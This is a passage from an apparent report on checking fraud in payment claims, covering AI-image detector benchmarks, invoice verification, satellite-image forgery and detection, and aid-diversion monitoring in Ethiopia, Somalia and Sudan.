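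In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 detectors on pictures from recent generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. Detectors that had scored 91–96% on an older benchmark, which used generators from 2022 or earlier, scored only 52–79% on the new pictures. Some detectors erred mostly in one direction. DINO-Det, the most accurate of the existing detectors, passed about 95% of genuine pictures but caught only 29% of those from Nano Banana 2. UniFD caught none from either company. LOTA caught about 90% of generated pictures but also flagged more than 90% of genuine ones.

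Retraining the detectors helps a lot. After Jiang and colleagues trained them on pictures from a recent generator, Qwen-Image, a detector called LTD rose from 56% to 93%. A company that updates its detector often can therefore do much better than the first results suggest, at least until the next generator comes out.

Retrained detectors still did poorly on partial edits. Jiang and colleagues also used AI tools to remove or replace objects in real photographs, and the retrained detectors had a balanced accuracy of only 52–63% on these images. In one version, software regenerated a rectangle covering 30% of each picture, and 15 of the 17 original detectors scored between 45% and 55%. A contractor who uses software to add the missing courses to a real photograph of a half-built wall is making this kind of edit.

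JPEG compression also makes detection harder, because lower quality settings discard more of the fine detail that detectors rely on. The table compares some results from DailyBench, after retraining, with others from *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which introduced the CuRe detector.

| Test | Detector | Balanced accuracy at high JPEG quality | At low JPEG quality |
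|---|---|---|---|
| DailyBench (quality 90, then 50) | LTD | 93% | 78% |
| | DDA | 84% | 57% |
| | FPD, the team's own | 96% | 89% |
| CuRe's test (quality 100, then 30) | GAPL | 91% | 75% |
| | DDA | 85% | 71% |
| | CuRe, the team's own | 93% | 90% |

In both tests, the detector that held up best came from the team that ran the test, so a buyer should wait for results from other teams. CuRe's test pictures also came from generators no newer than 2024. Resizing does less consistent damage. DDA scored 82% on pictures at three-quarters size and 75% at half size, while GAPL stayed at about 93%. Another new detector, described in *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), had the best average over fourteen kinds of damage, 92.1%, but fell behind two rivals when the pictures were halved in size or heavily compressed. Messaging apps often do both,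 so a ministry that collects original files through its own website makes its detectors more likely to work and also preserves any signatures.

Some detectors need no training. One type has part of an image generator take a picture apart and rebuild it, on the theory that it will rebuild generated pictures more faithfully. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested this on 1,500 pictures. A random fake scored as more suspicious than a random genuine picture 74% of the time with one way of comparing the original and the rebuilt picture, and about 83% of the time with another. A verifier who buys such a tool may never be told about technical choices of this kind.

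These scores may not carry over to photographs of building sites. Jiang and colleagues kept only pictures that a program rated as attractive, and few photographs of a muddy trench would qualify. Their sets of pictures from the two commercial generators were also fairly small.

General vision-language models, which can describe a picture and answer questions about it, are not an easy replacement, because they missed many of the harder fakes in the test by Tan and colleagues. They may be more useful for making objections like those Reddit users raised in the Hobart case, such as asking where all that water would go.

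### 670 flags and 180 false photographs

Like recapture checks, detectors can be wrong about most of the photographs they flag when few photographs are false. Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 photographs, of which 200 (2%) are false. A detector that catches 90% of the false photographs and has a 5% false alarm rate will flag 180 false photographs and 490 of the 9,800 genuine ones. About 27% of the 670 flagged photographs are false, and the other 73% come from honest contractors.

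This example favors the detector. It assumes that every false photograph was generated, but we wouldn't expect a detector to flag staged or misplaced photographs more often than honest ones. It also assumes that the detector catches 90% of generated photographs, whichever generator the forger used. The table adds a case where half of the false photographs are staged or misplaced, and two cases that use rates Jiang and colleagues measured before retraining.

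| Detector, applied to 10,000 photographs with 200 false | False photographs flagged | Genuine photographs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, false alarm rate 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| The same, with half the false photographs staged or misplaced | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| DINO-Det against Nano Banana 2 (29% and 5.3%) | 59 | 520 | 10% |
| NPR against GPT-Image 2 (91% and 38%) | 182 | 3,720 | 5% |

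In the main example, 9,330 photographs pass the test and 20 of them are false, about 0.2%, so a pass is reassuring. With DINO-Det's measured rates, 141 false photographs pass, and a pass lowers the chance that a photograph is false only from 2% to 1.5%.

A detector is more useful on photographs already under suspicion. If simpler tests pick out 500 photographs, of which 100 are false, the detector in the main example flags 90 of those 100 and 20 genuine ones, so 82% of its flags are right. This figure holds only if the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the reasons for suspicion. Over-sharpening by a cheap phone, for example, might make a genuine photograph look odd to the reviewer and also trigger the detector.

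Verifiers should also ask which photographs a seller used to measure its detector's false alarm rate. If they were sharp and uncompressed, the rate could be much higher on pictures from old phones, and the extra false alarms would mostly affect poorer claimants.

### Invoices, receipts and reports

Detectors can also examine pictures of documents, but knowing whether AI made the file is less useful there. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on text-heavy images made with GPT-Image-2. The detector NPR performed best, and JPEG compression hurt it most. A scanned or photographed receipt has usually been compressed before it reaches an accounts office. The generated images in the test were PNGs while some of the real ones were JPEGs, which may have made the detectors look better than they are.

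A forger can also type a false invoice in a word processor and export it as a PDF. Since no generator was used, there is nothing for a detector to find. But an honest contractor with poor English may have a chatbot write the whole progress report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its model Claude. Such a mark could show that AI wrote a report, but not whether the drains described in it exist. A dishonest contractor could probably also remove the mark by having another model rewrite the text.

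A verifier learns more by checking whether the supposed issuer exists and can confirm the transaction. In Hobart, ABC checked whether issuers existed by looking up their registration numbers, writing to their email addresses and checking their street addresses. For a payment on a school, the engineer should take the supplier's telephone number from an official register, because a forger can print a friend's number on the invoice. The engineer can then ask the supplier for its own copy and compare the date, quantity and price. This call exposes a forger who has used a real firm's name, but not a small supplier who is colluding with the contractor.

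Details within the documents can also show that they were fabricated. If a cement dealer numbers its invoices in order and the contractor's invoices from January, March and June are numbered 101, 102 and 103, the dealer apparently invoiced no other customers between those dates, which suggests the invoices may be fake. A forger who asks for realistic gaps when generating the invoices may avoid such mistakes.

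### How common AI-made claims are

The 2% in the worked example is an assumption, and the figures published by sellers of anti-fraud services don't provide a measured rate to replace it. SAS, which sells image-detection software to insurers, estimates in *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* that about one in ten property and casualty insurance losses in the US includes fraud, but that covers fraud of every kind. The article also mentions an insurer with a "surge" in fraudulent receipt images, without saying how many there were. In a survey by SAS and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, only 7% of anti-fraud staff thought their organisation was more than moderately prepared for AI-assisted fraud. This doesn't show how common such fraud is, because a firm could be badly prepared for something that rarely happens.

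SAS also made sample fakes, including photographs of a real car with a generated crack in the windscreen and a coffee table with a false crack. These are small edits to real pictures, the kind that detectors did worst on in DailyBench. SAS gives no accuracy figures for its product.

Restaurants report similar trouble with refunds. *AI Food Fraud* (Clark, 2026) describes a report by Food Alert, a consultancy to food businesses, on customers who send generated pictures of rotten or undercooked food. Food Alert also has an interest in the problem, and the article doesn't give a rate. Its technical director, Annabel Kyle, said the firm was seeing a bigger trend in threatening emails, apparently written by AI, from customers whose complaints had been rejected. The interviews with Chinese merchants by Zhang and colleagues also show how refund fraud works but not how often it happens.

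Counting detector flags would not give the base rate. In the worked example, the detector flags 6.7% of photographs although only 2% are false, and it would flag 5% even if every photograph were genuine. A seller who presented the share of flagged claims as the share of fraud would more than triple the true figure. To find its own base rate, a payer needs to check a random sample of claims thoroughly by other means, including claims that passed every test.

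## Satellite images: what they show and how false ones are found

A contractor chooses what to photograph on a building site but doesn't control the satellites that pass over it. The companies and space agencies that run the satellites may have recorded the site for years before anyone made a claim about it. A verifier who gets the images directly from these operators doesn't have to rely on the claimant's photographs. Satellite images show much less than photographs taken on the ground, though, and an image file that the claimant supplies can be as false as any other picture.

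### Pixels, passes and cloud

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres wide. Commercial operators sell images with pixels about 3 metres wide, and the sharpest have pixels of about 0.3 metres.

| Pixel width | Road 6 m wide | School roof, 20 m by 8 m | One hectare of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.6 of a pixel | 2 by 0.8 pixels | 100 pixels |
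| 3 m | 2 pixels | about 7 by 3 pixels | about 1,100 pixels |
| 0.3 m | 20 pixels | about 67 by 27 pixels | about 111,000 pixels |

A road narrower than a pixel can show up in a satellite image, because each pixel records the average of everything inside it. Suppose a field reflects 10% of the light and a gravel road reflects 25%. A 10-metre pixel crossed by a six-metre road reflects 19%, so the road appears as a faint line. But a concrete track three metres wide that reflects 40% also gives 19%. An analyst with this image could report that something crosses the field, but not that the contractor built the road to its full width. With 3-metre pixels, the six-metre road is two pixels wide, enough to tell it from a footpath. With 0.3-metre pixels, a road built one metre too narrow is about three pixels short of its full width.

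Revisit time is the gap between one satellite pass and the next. Sentinel-2 satellites cover most land about every five days, or six times a month, but their cameras can't photograph the ground through cloud. If each pass has a 40% chance of clear sky, the chance of at least one clear image in a month is 95%. In a rainy season with a 10% chance per pass, that falls to 47%. The real figure is probably lower, because cloudy weather tends to last for several passes.

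Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night because they send out radio pulses and record the echoes. *DOST, PhilSA sign MOA*, from the Philippine government research institute DOST-ASTI, describes ground stations in Quezon City and Davao that receive both radar and ordinary images. A radar image shows the strength of the echoes instead of colours. Metal roofs and upright walls usually look bright, and calm water looks dark. Radar can therefore help to confirm that a building has appeared during the rainy season, but a reviewer without training will find the images hard to read.

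### What shows up from above

In *change detection*, software lines up two images of the same place and measures how each pixel has changed. For forests, a common measure compares near-infrared light, which healthy leaves reflect strongly, with red light, which they absorb:

vegetation index = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

If a patch of forest reflects 40% of near-infrared light and 4% of red, its vegetation index is 0.82. If somebody clears it and the bare soil reflects 30% of near-infrared and 20% of red, the index falls to 0.2. The software flags every pixel where the index has dropped by more than a chosen amount. Trees that shed their leaves in the dry season also lower the index, so the verifier should compare images from the same month in different years. If the two images are misaligned by a pixel, false changes will appear along the edge of every field.

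This works well for large clearings. Five hectares of cleared forest cover 500 pixels at 10-metre resolution. A single tree with a crown eight metres wide covers less than one pixel, so the same software could miss much of the damage from selective logging. Even a perfect map of forest loss isn't enough to calculate how many credits a project has earned, because that also depends on the baseline, as in the Kariba dispute.

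Building progress is also visible if the images are sharp enough. A series of dated images could show a school site as scrub in January, bare earth in March, a pale concrete slab in May and a metal roof in August. The stage between the slab and the roof is the hardest to check because a wall 20 centimetres thick is narrower than even a 0.3-metre pixel, but the wall's shadow can indicate its height. With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a finished three-metre wall casts a shadow about ten pixels wide, and a waist-high one casts a shadow about three pixels wide. An engineer could use this difference to check a claim that the walls are finished.

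A satellite image cannot show whether a family is using its kitchen stove or how thick the concrete in a road is. A road six metres wide needs 1,200 cubic metres of concrete per kilometre if the contractor pours it 20 centimetres thick, and 600 at 10 centimetres. Both roads look the same from above, however sharp the image, so an inspector has to drill out a sample to measure the thickness.

### The Philippine agreement

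In July 2025 the head of the Philippine public works department (DPWH) admitted that it had no monitoring system for some flood-control projects, according to GMA Network. On 3 November, under a new secretary, the department signed an agreement with the national space agency (PhilSA) to monitor its projects by satellite. Manila Bulletin's *DPWH, PhilSA adopt satellite technology for real-time infrastructure oversight* (2025) reported that one aim was to curb "ghost" projects, which exist only on paper.

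The best feature of the agreement is that contractors don't supply the images. PhilSA will use its own archive, open satellite data and commercial subscriptions. Because the archive goes back to before the contracts, an investigator can also check what stood on a site before work was supposed to begin. In the German scheme, images of this kind showed that work on a project had started too early.

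DZRH's *DPWH and PhilSA ink MOA to use space technology for infra monitoring* describes the agreement as a way to minimise on-site inspections, which may be its weakest feature. Relying on satellite images makes sense for finding projects that don't exist at all. But when a flood wall does exist, much of what the government paid for is underground, and the top of a wall half a metre thick is less than two pixels wide in the sharpest images. PhilSA made a better arrangement for the island province of Palawan in February 2026. It will map land cover from space, and the local environmental council will check the maps against data from the ground, according to Asia Research News' *Space data to support environmental protection for Palawan and Tubbataha*.

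PhilSA's main result so far is its help with an inquiry into past flood-control works. Angelo reported in *Eyes in the sky* in June 2026 that the agency was supplying images to the Ombudsman, the country's anti-corruption prosecutor. The national space council also passed a resolution to streamline the use of satellite data for planning and monitoring infrastructure. Angelo gives no count of projects checked, false claims found or payments stopped, so it isn't yet possible to judge how well the monitoring works. The country's own new satellite, MULA, could launch in April 2027.

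### How forgers make a false scene

The simplest forgery is to give a genuine image a false date or place. A forger can also copy a patch, such as a roof or a stretch of road, and paste it elsewhere in the same image or into a different one. Blurring the patch's edges hides the join.

Generative tools add two more methods. The first is to generate a whole scene from a written description or a map. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Deep fake geography* with a street map of Tacoma, Washington. They trained a generator to fill in the map with landscape features from Seattle and Beijing, producing a nonexistent city with Tacoma's layout. Later generators give the user more control. *D2-CDIG*, by a different team (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), describes one that takes in terrain heights, cloud and fog. *Object Fidelity Diffusion for Remote Sensing Image Generation* describes another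 that draws individual objects more accurately.

The second method is *inpainting*, in which software regenerates one part of a real image and leaves the rest alone. It suits a dishonest claimant better than inventing a whole landscape, which would have to match any river and hills the verifier knows around the site. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US did this well with a program called RSPaint. The user gives it a base image, marks the area to change and supplies a picture of the object to add. RSPaint tends to stretch the object to fill the marked area, and it does badly if that area is too small a share of the image. The team solved both problems by working on a crop around the site, making the marked area the object's true size in metres,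 and pasting the result back into the full image. A patient forger could add a school to an empty plot in the same way.

A carbon developer might instead want to remove five hectares of cleared land from an image, because clearing counts against a forest project. An inpainting tool could cover the land with trees copied from the forest next to it.

In March, Chopra (2026) reported in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, had posted "before" and "after" images of a US radar it said Iran had destroyed in Qatar. The German broadcaster DW traced the "before" image to a Google Earth view of a US naval base in Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025. The vehicles were parked in exactly the same positions. The "after" image was the same view, altered with AI to show damage. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods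 social media* noted that it included buildings missing from the "before" image, and that Google's detector had found a SynthID watermark.

The claim had some basis, though. DW also found that Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain and that genuine images from two satellite companies showed damage there. As in the Hobart case, finding that the image was false was not enough to establish what had happened.

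### Why viewers miss false scenes

Most people have never seen their own village from directly above, so they have little to compare a satellite image with. They can easily excuse oddities that would give away a fake photograph of a face or a kitchen. According to Help Net Security's *AI can alter geospatial data to create deepfake geography*, viewers may blame strange colours and shadows on poor image quality. Satellite photographs also look so authoritative that people forget they can be false, according to Open Forum's *Data literacy is the best weapon against fake satellite images*.

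In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024) tested how well people can tell real overhead images from generated ones. They showed four people 836 images of places such as farmland and car parks. Of these, 210 were real and the rest came from three versions of the Stable Diffusion generator. The viewers accepted 57% of the fakes from the best version as real, and 33% from the worst. They also rejected 25% of the real images.

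Across the three versions, the viewers called 75% of real images and 48% of false ones real, so a viewer's opinion that an image was real had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. There were only four viewers, none of them knew the places in the images, and generators have improved since. An engineer who knows the site would do better. But the result fits with tests on ordinary pictures, such as one in which 165 people averaged 54% (Pavão 2025, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*).

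### What detection studies found

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect their Tacoma fakes. They gave a program 26 measurements of the colour, sharpness and texture of each of 8,064 images, half of them genuine. According to Defense One's *A Better Way to Spot Deep-Faked Satellite Images*, the program caught 94% of the fakes but was right 73% of the time overall, because it flagged many genuine images as fake. If 73% is the share of all images it judged correctly, it wrongly flagged nearly half of the genuine ones.

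Neural networks later scored much higher. In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) used 138,064 images from two existing collections to train and test two kinds of network, keeping 5% of the images for the final test. A vision transformer, which compares distant parts of an image, was right 95.11% of the time. The older kind, which concentrates on small patches, was right 87.02% of the time. Yerzhanuly lists repeated patterns, roads that stop abruptly and mismatched shadows as common signs of a fake.

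However, Yerzhanuly's test images came from the same collections as the training images, and the fakes came mainly from two older generators. In *RSFAKE-1M*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested existing detectors, without retraining, on 500,000 genuine images and 500,000 fakes they had made with ten newer models. The detectors were right only 50–61% of the time. One of them, SAFE, had scored 99.75% on the collection of Tacoma fakes but scored only 55% on the new collection.

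A network that Tan and colleagues trained on the million images scored 99.88% on images it hadn't seen from the same collection, but 83% on one older collection, 60% on another and 46% on the Tacoma fakes, because it had mostly learned to recognise images from those ten models.

In August 2026, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues released a set that they recommend for evaluation, not for training. It contains only 60 images, 30 genuine and 30 altered. Of the altered images, ten have a random patch pasted in, ten have a carefully placed object such as a building or a runway, and ten have an inpainted object. Each image comes with a map of the altered pixels, the coordinates and details of how the satellite took the original. The team didn't test any detector on the set.

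The set has too few images to show that a detector is good, but it can expose a bad one. If a detector catches all ten inpainted images, its true success rate could still be as low as about 74%. If it wrongly flags none of the 30 genuine images, its false alarm rate could still be almost 10%, which would mean nearly 1,000 false accusations in a scheme with 10,000 honest claims. But a detector that misses nine of the ten inpainted images is not worth buying to look for inpainting.

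In November the Oak Ridge laboratory followed this with a larger collection of 18,410 images, described in *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026). It contains genuine images from six sources, fakes from eight generators, and pasted and inpainted images. The researchers trained five detectors on part of the collection, then tested them on similar images and on a mix of genuine images from new sources and fakes from three new generators.

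| Detector | Correct on familiar sources and generators | Correct on new ones | Genuine images wrongly flagged (new sources) | RSPaint images caught (new generators) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 65% | 70% | 32% | 47% |
| AIDE | 99% | 81% | 18% | 52% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 69% | 46% | 58% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 82% | 7% | 30% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 79% | 21% | 51% |

The last column matters most for payments, because RSPaint changes part of a real scene. DINOv3-sup had the best overall score on new images and the fewest false alarms, but it caught only 30% of the RSPaint images. In a batch of 1,000 images with 20 fakes of this kind, it would flag about 6 fakes and 66 genuine images, so about one flag in twelve would be right. It caught 97% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a general-purpose generator that drew whole scenes. Arndt and colleagues found that many of those fakes had obvious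 flaws, such as rows of tiny identical buildings.

The false alarms would affect some claimants more than others. Genuine images with cloud, low contrast, or no buildings or trees were among those the detectors most often got wrong. Co-SPY wrongly flagged 272 of the 333 genuine images from one source. A verifier who ran such a detector on images of remote farmland or desert could therefore accuse many honest people.

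Programs that mark the altered part of an image also do worse on unfamiliar fakes. They are usually measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of altered pixels that the program finds with the share of its marked pixels that are altered. A perfect score is 1. A program called TruFor scored 0.951 on the collection it had trained on and 0.266 on GDD. After training on GDD, it scored 0.795 there. All the inpainted images in GDD come from one program, so the score might drop again on fakes made with another.

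### Getting the scene from the archive

A verifier can avoid most of these problems by asking the claimant only for the place and date, then downloading the image from the satellite operator or a public archive. The coordinates should come from the contract or an official map, because a dishonest contractor could supply those of somebody else's road.

If the claimant has already submitted an image, the verifier should ask which satellite took it, when, and what identifier the operator gave the scene. The verifier then downloads that scene and compares it with the submitted image. DW's check of the Tehran Times images worked in much the same way. It would have exposed the false location even if the forger had used a generator that adds no watermark.

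Checking a satellite image against archived images of the same place doesn't depend on how well a forger has disguised the changes, so better image generators don't make the check less reliable. It also catches old images with new dates, which detectors miss. The result is easier to contest than a detector's score. If a contractor claims to have built a road and the archive shows an empty field, the contractor can reply that the coordinates are wrong or that cloud hid the road, and the verifier can check either explanation.

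An image taken by a second satellite on about the same date is a further check, even if it is much coarser. Suppose a developer submits an image with 0.3-metre pixels that shows unbroken forest, and the only other image from that week has 10-metre pixels. To make the two roughly comparable, the verifier can average each block of 33 by 33 pixels in the sharp image into one pixel. If the developer has painted trees over a five-hectare clearing, the coarse image will still show about 500 pixels of bare soil. The comparison would reveal a false school roof less clearly, because the roof covers less than two pixels.

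The second image should come from a different operator where possible. If the sky was cloudy, a radar image may be the only choice. Defense One points out that US intelligence agencies, unlike the public, can check public images against classified ones. A ministry or carbon registry has to rely on public and commercial sources, which are usually enough to check claims about roads, roofs and forests.

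### Shadows and the date

The shadow test that can expose a photograph's false date also works on satellite images. A shadow on level ground has this length:

shadow length = height of the object ÷ tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon

At noon in late December, the sun over Manila is about 52 degrees above the southern horizon, so a ten-metre building casts a shadow about 7.8 metres long towards the north. At noon in late June, the sun is about 81 degrees up and slightly to the north, so the shadow is about 1.5 metres long and points south. In an image with 0.3-metre pixels, those shadows are about 26 and 5 pixels long. If a contractor relabels a June image as December, both the length and the direction of the shadow will probably be wrong.

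Satellites such as Sentinel-2 pass over in mid-morning, when shadows point partly west, and the operator lists the sun's angle with each scene. A verifier can check whether the shadow of an object of known height, such as a water tower, is the right length for that angle, and whether other shadows in the image point the same way.

An old image taken at the right time of year will pass a shadow test, as with photographs from the ground. An inpainting program may also copy the direction of nearby shadows, and sloping ground changes the length of shadows. Yerzhanuly names mismatched shadows as a sign of fakes but doesn't measure how many fakes a shadow test would catch. The test is best used when the archive has no image for the stated date.

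### Custody records

Someone can still falsify an archive image after downloading it. For a forest project, a consultant might download a scene, crop it to the project boundary, correct the colours and run a program that sorts pixels into forest and bare land. The VVB may receive only the finished map. A consultant paid by the developer could manipulate any of those steps to support the claim, for example by moving the boundary to exclude a clearing.

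A custody record lets an auditor repeat the work. It should include:

- the operator's identifier for the scene, and where and when somebody downloaded it
- a hash of the original file, with a trusted time stamp
- the project boundary, and who supplied it
- each processing step, with the software version and settings
- the name of the person who did the work

The auditor can then download the scene again, rerun the steps and compare the maps. Operators sometimes reprocess their archives to correct errors, so the new file's hash may differ even if nobody has tampered with the image. The verifier should therefore keep the original file as well as its hash, and compare the pixel values before drawing any conclusion.

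### When there is no second source

The archive check fails if the only image comes from the claimant. Operators don't routinely photograph every place at 0.3 metres, so a customer often has to order the image, which the industry calls *tasking*. If a contractor orders one, there may be no other sharp image from that week. The verifier can ask the operator to confirm the order and send a copy, but the operator may refuse because of its contract with the customer. If the image came from a drone, there is no outside operator to ask.

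A verifier can order its own satellite image instead of relying on one it was given. DOST-ASTI's *DOST inks MOA with NSC for SAR with AIS Project implementation* describes a website where Philippine agencies can request images from NovaSAR-1, a radar satellite. This works for a road, which will still be there next month, but not for something no longer visible, such as the steel in a foundation after concrete has covered it. A new image can also show a staged scene. A contractor could spread a thin layer of bitumen over bare earth, which would look like a road in satellite images until the first heavy rain.

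Operators can also withhold images. During the war between the US and Iran, Planet Labs lengthened the delay before it released images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The Decoder also described accounts that posed as independent analysts and passed off generated satellite images as real. A two-week delay is a minor inconvenience for a ministry that pays builders every month. But a donor that must decide within days whether to send repair money to a bombed hospital might have only the claimant's image to go on, and would have to treat it like any other picture from the claimant. The donor could pay a small first instalment and wait for the operator to release its images before paying the rest.

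## Aid deliveries, recipient lists and surveys

A satellite can show a food warehouse and a line of trucks, but not whether a family received its flour, and the family will have eaten the flour within weeks. Donors who can't send staff to a war zone rely on records of the handover. A donor usually pays a UN agency or an international charity, which may pay a local organisation to run the distribution. Each organisation reports to whoever pays it, so most of the evidence comes from the organisations whose claims need checking.

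### From the warehouse to the household

Suppose a donor pays for 50 tonnes of flour, one 50-kilogram sack for each of 1,000 families. The driver carries a *waybill*, which lists the load, and a local organisation signs it on arrival. Its staff check each family against a recipient list, hand out the sacks and take photographs. Later a monitor may visit, and the donor may phone some of the families or run a complaints line.

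| Evidence | Who controls it | How it can be false or fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Waybill | Transporter and local organisation | Both sign for 1,000 sacks when 800 arrived |
| Truck's GPS track | Transporter or UN agency | The truck makes the trip with part of the load |
| Distribution photographs | Local organisation | They show an earlier distribution, or families who must give the sacks back |
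| Recipient list | Whoever registers the families, often local leaders | It includes invented families or leaves out real ones |
| Fingerprint or card check | UN agency's system, operated by local staff | The right person collects the food and then loses half of it |
| Third-party monitor | Firm hired by the donor or the agency | The monitor takes a bribe or visits only the safe sites |
| Phone calls to recipients | The caller, but the local organisation may supply the numbers | An accomplice answers, or a frightened recipient says all is well |
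| Complaint line | Usually the agency that delivers the aid | People stay silent from fear or have no signal |

Comparing two of these records can reveal a problem even when both come from the same organisation. In an internal audit of its work in Ethiopia, the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, found that local partners had reported some consignments as fully distributed by April 2025, while stock reports from May showed part of that food still in their warehouses (WFP, 2025).

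### Ethiopia: three officers and $1.4 billion

In 2021, when Ethiopia was at risk of famine, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) adopted what it called a "no regrets" approach of sending much more food even though it couldn't monitor the deliveries adequately. According to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025), three officers oversaw 15 food awards worth $1.4 billion. One of them was responsible for ten of these awards, worth nearly $1 billion, and 30 others. Staff relied mainly on video meetings every two weeks with the World Food Programme and Catholic Relief Services, which led the two main food operations. An official said the meetings gave staff "rose-colored glasses" because the partners chose what to share.

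USAID resumed regular field visits to Ethiopia's northern region of Tigray in February 2023, and in March its staff found that food aid was being diverted on a large scale and sold in markets. Further visits found diversion in six of the country's eleven regions and one of its two chartered cities. USAID stopped food aid to the whole country from June until November, so people uninvolved in the diversion also lost their rations. The field visits exposed the diversion, though the inspector general concluded that better remote monitoring might have done so earlier.

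The records could hardly have exposed it, because WFP never saw the families' names, so nobody had to invent a family. According to WFP, local authorities chose the recipients and gave the agency only total numbers for each area. At distribution points, staff matched names, signatures or thumbprints against paper lists, and in many cases community leaders collected the food for households and shared it out by their own criteria.

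WFP's own investigators examined three regions and found no evidence of a large-scale scheme by its staff or partners to divert food before distribution. They found that recipients were reselling a lot of it. Families told auditors that they sold food to pay for soap, clean water, transport or the milling of their maize. The investigation doesn't rule out the diversion that USAID reported, because incidents for which local officials or community leaders appear responsible fall outside the investigators' mandate. But because recipients resell food, a sack of donated wheat on a market stall is weak evidence of theft.

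### Somalia: money that arrived and left again

In Somalia, most of the documented diversion happened after delivery. Investigators found diversion at all 55 camps for displaced people covered in a leaked 2023 UN report, according to TimesLIVE (2023). The UN did not estimate how much aid was lost.

*Aid diversion and corruption in Somalia*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, reports that many camps stand on private land and that the people who run them, known as gatekeepers, demanded up to half of each cash payment. In one study of Mogadishu and Baidoa, a family that received $100 might hand over $10 for rent, $10 for security, $10 for employees of the local authority, an aid group or the UN, and $20 as the camp owner's profit. Devex reports that landowners, clan leaders and police threatened to arrest or beat people who refused to pay, or to cut off their aid.

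In such a case, every delivery record can be true, and the bank or phone company can prove that the right woman received the right sum on the right day. But the donor paid for her to eat, and the records end when she is paid, so they can't show whether she did. U4 also cites researchers who dispute the word "extortion", arguing that camp owners invested in land and services that neither the state nor aid agencies provided. Their argument is stronger for the rent than for the threats.

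Gatekeepers also invented recipients. When WFP commissioned a new register of camps near Baidoa, the estimated number of households in need was 45% lower than on the old one. A change in how surveyors defined need may explain some of the gap, but U4 considers it possible evidence of "ghost" households.

### What fingerprints can and cannot stop

A biometric register stores a fingerprint, face or iris scan for each person, and software compares every new entry with all the others. This makes it hard to register the same person more than once. WFP introduced such a register in Ethiopia after 2023. By May 2025 auditors had found 33,391 duplicate records in it, although only 943 of the people with duplicate records appeared in the food collection records.

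WFP wasn't yet checking fingerprints when people collected their food, because it was still buying the devices. Recipients scanned a QR code instead, so a camp manager who held fifty families' codes could have collected fifty rations. The auditors also found that some users of the system could both restore a household to the list and approve the change. During an earlier registration, up to seven staff shared one device in a day, and some used more than ten devices, which makes it difficult to trace a suspicious entry to the person who made it.

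A check at collection would mainly stop ghost recipients and people who collect twice. It would not have protected the Somali family that had to hand over $50 afterwards. It also costs money. WFP estimated that the whole redesign in Ethiopia, including the pause in deliveries, added $88.9 million, most of it the recurring cost of working through charities instead of regional governments. The Ethiopia office spent $420 million on its operations in 2024.

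### Third-party monitors and the 2025 cuts

A donor whose staff can't reach an area can hire a *third-party monitor*, a firm or charity that visits sites, counts stock and interviews recipients. USAID had no such monitor for its food aid in Ethiopia before 2023. It estimated that planning for one could take three to nine months and hiring one could take up to 18 more, so staff doubted a monitor would arrive before the war ended.

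A monitor's independence also needs checking. U4 cites reports that monitors in the Somali region of Puntland took bribes to fabricate results, and it describes many monitoring firms as inexperienced. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, says that monitors in Yemen tend to collect figures on outputs, such as the number of sacks handed out, and not on whether the aid helped. Breaks in coverage are also common. WFP's Nigeria office lost four months of monitoring in 2023 because of problems with its monitors' contracts.

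In January 2025 the US government paused its foreign aid. According to an official advisory quoted by Defense One (2025), the freeze suspended all contracts for third-party monitoring of aid, including those for Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Gaza, Somalia and Syria. KVIA quotes the advisory's estimate that staffing decisions would remove about 90% of the workforce of USAID's humanitarian bureau, temporarily or permanently.

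USAID Office of Inspector General's *Sudan* (2026) examined the first half of 2025, when the agency had planned 21 monitoring visits in the country to cover awards worth $1.04 billion. The monitor made 11 of them, all in January, May and June. Officials blamed the fighting and the difficulty of getting access as well as the aid pause. USAID then handed the awards to the State Department without passing on its list of more than 45 unresolved irregularities, so the department could not follow them up.

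The US ended its aid projects in Afghanistan and the contracts for monitoring them at the same time, and the USAID Office of Inspector General (2025) warned that the sudden end increased the risk of fraud and lost assets. A USAID Office of Inspector General (2025) memorandum also reports that UN agencies and foreign charities that still deliver aid resist sharing information about possible misconduct.

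The US has since pledged $3.8 billion through the UN's humanitarian coordination office. The Washington Examiner's *UN struggling to protect foreign aid programs from bad actors* (2026) reports that the office recorded 48 cases of fraud, diversion and other obstacles in 18 countries between April and June, while tracking about half of that money. We can't tell whether 48 is high without knowing how many sites anyone checked, because a country with no monitors would report no cases.

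### AI-made proof of delivery

None of the diversion cases above involved evidence known to have come from an AI tool. AI-fabricated proof of delivery is so far a projected risk in aid rather than a documented practice. The generated picture of food packs in Davao City was posted on Facebook, not submitted as part of a request for payment.

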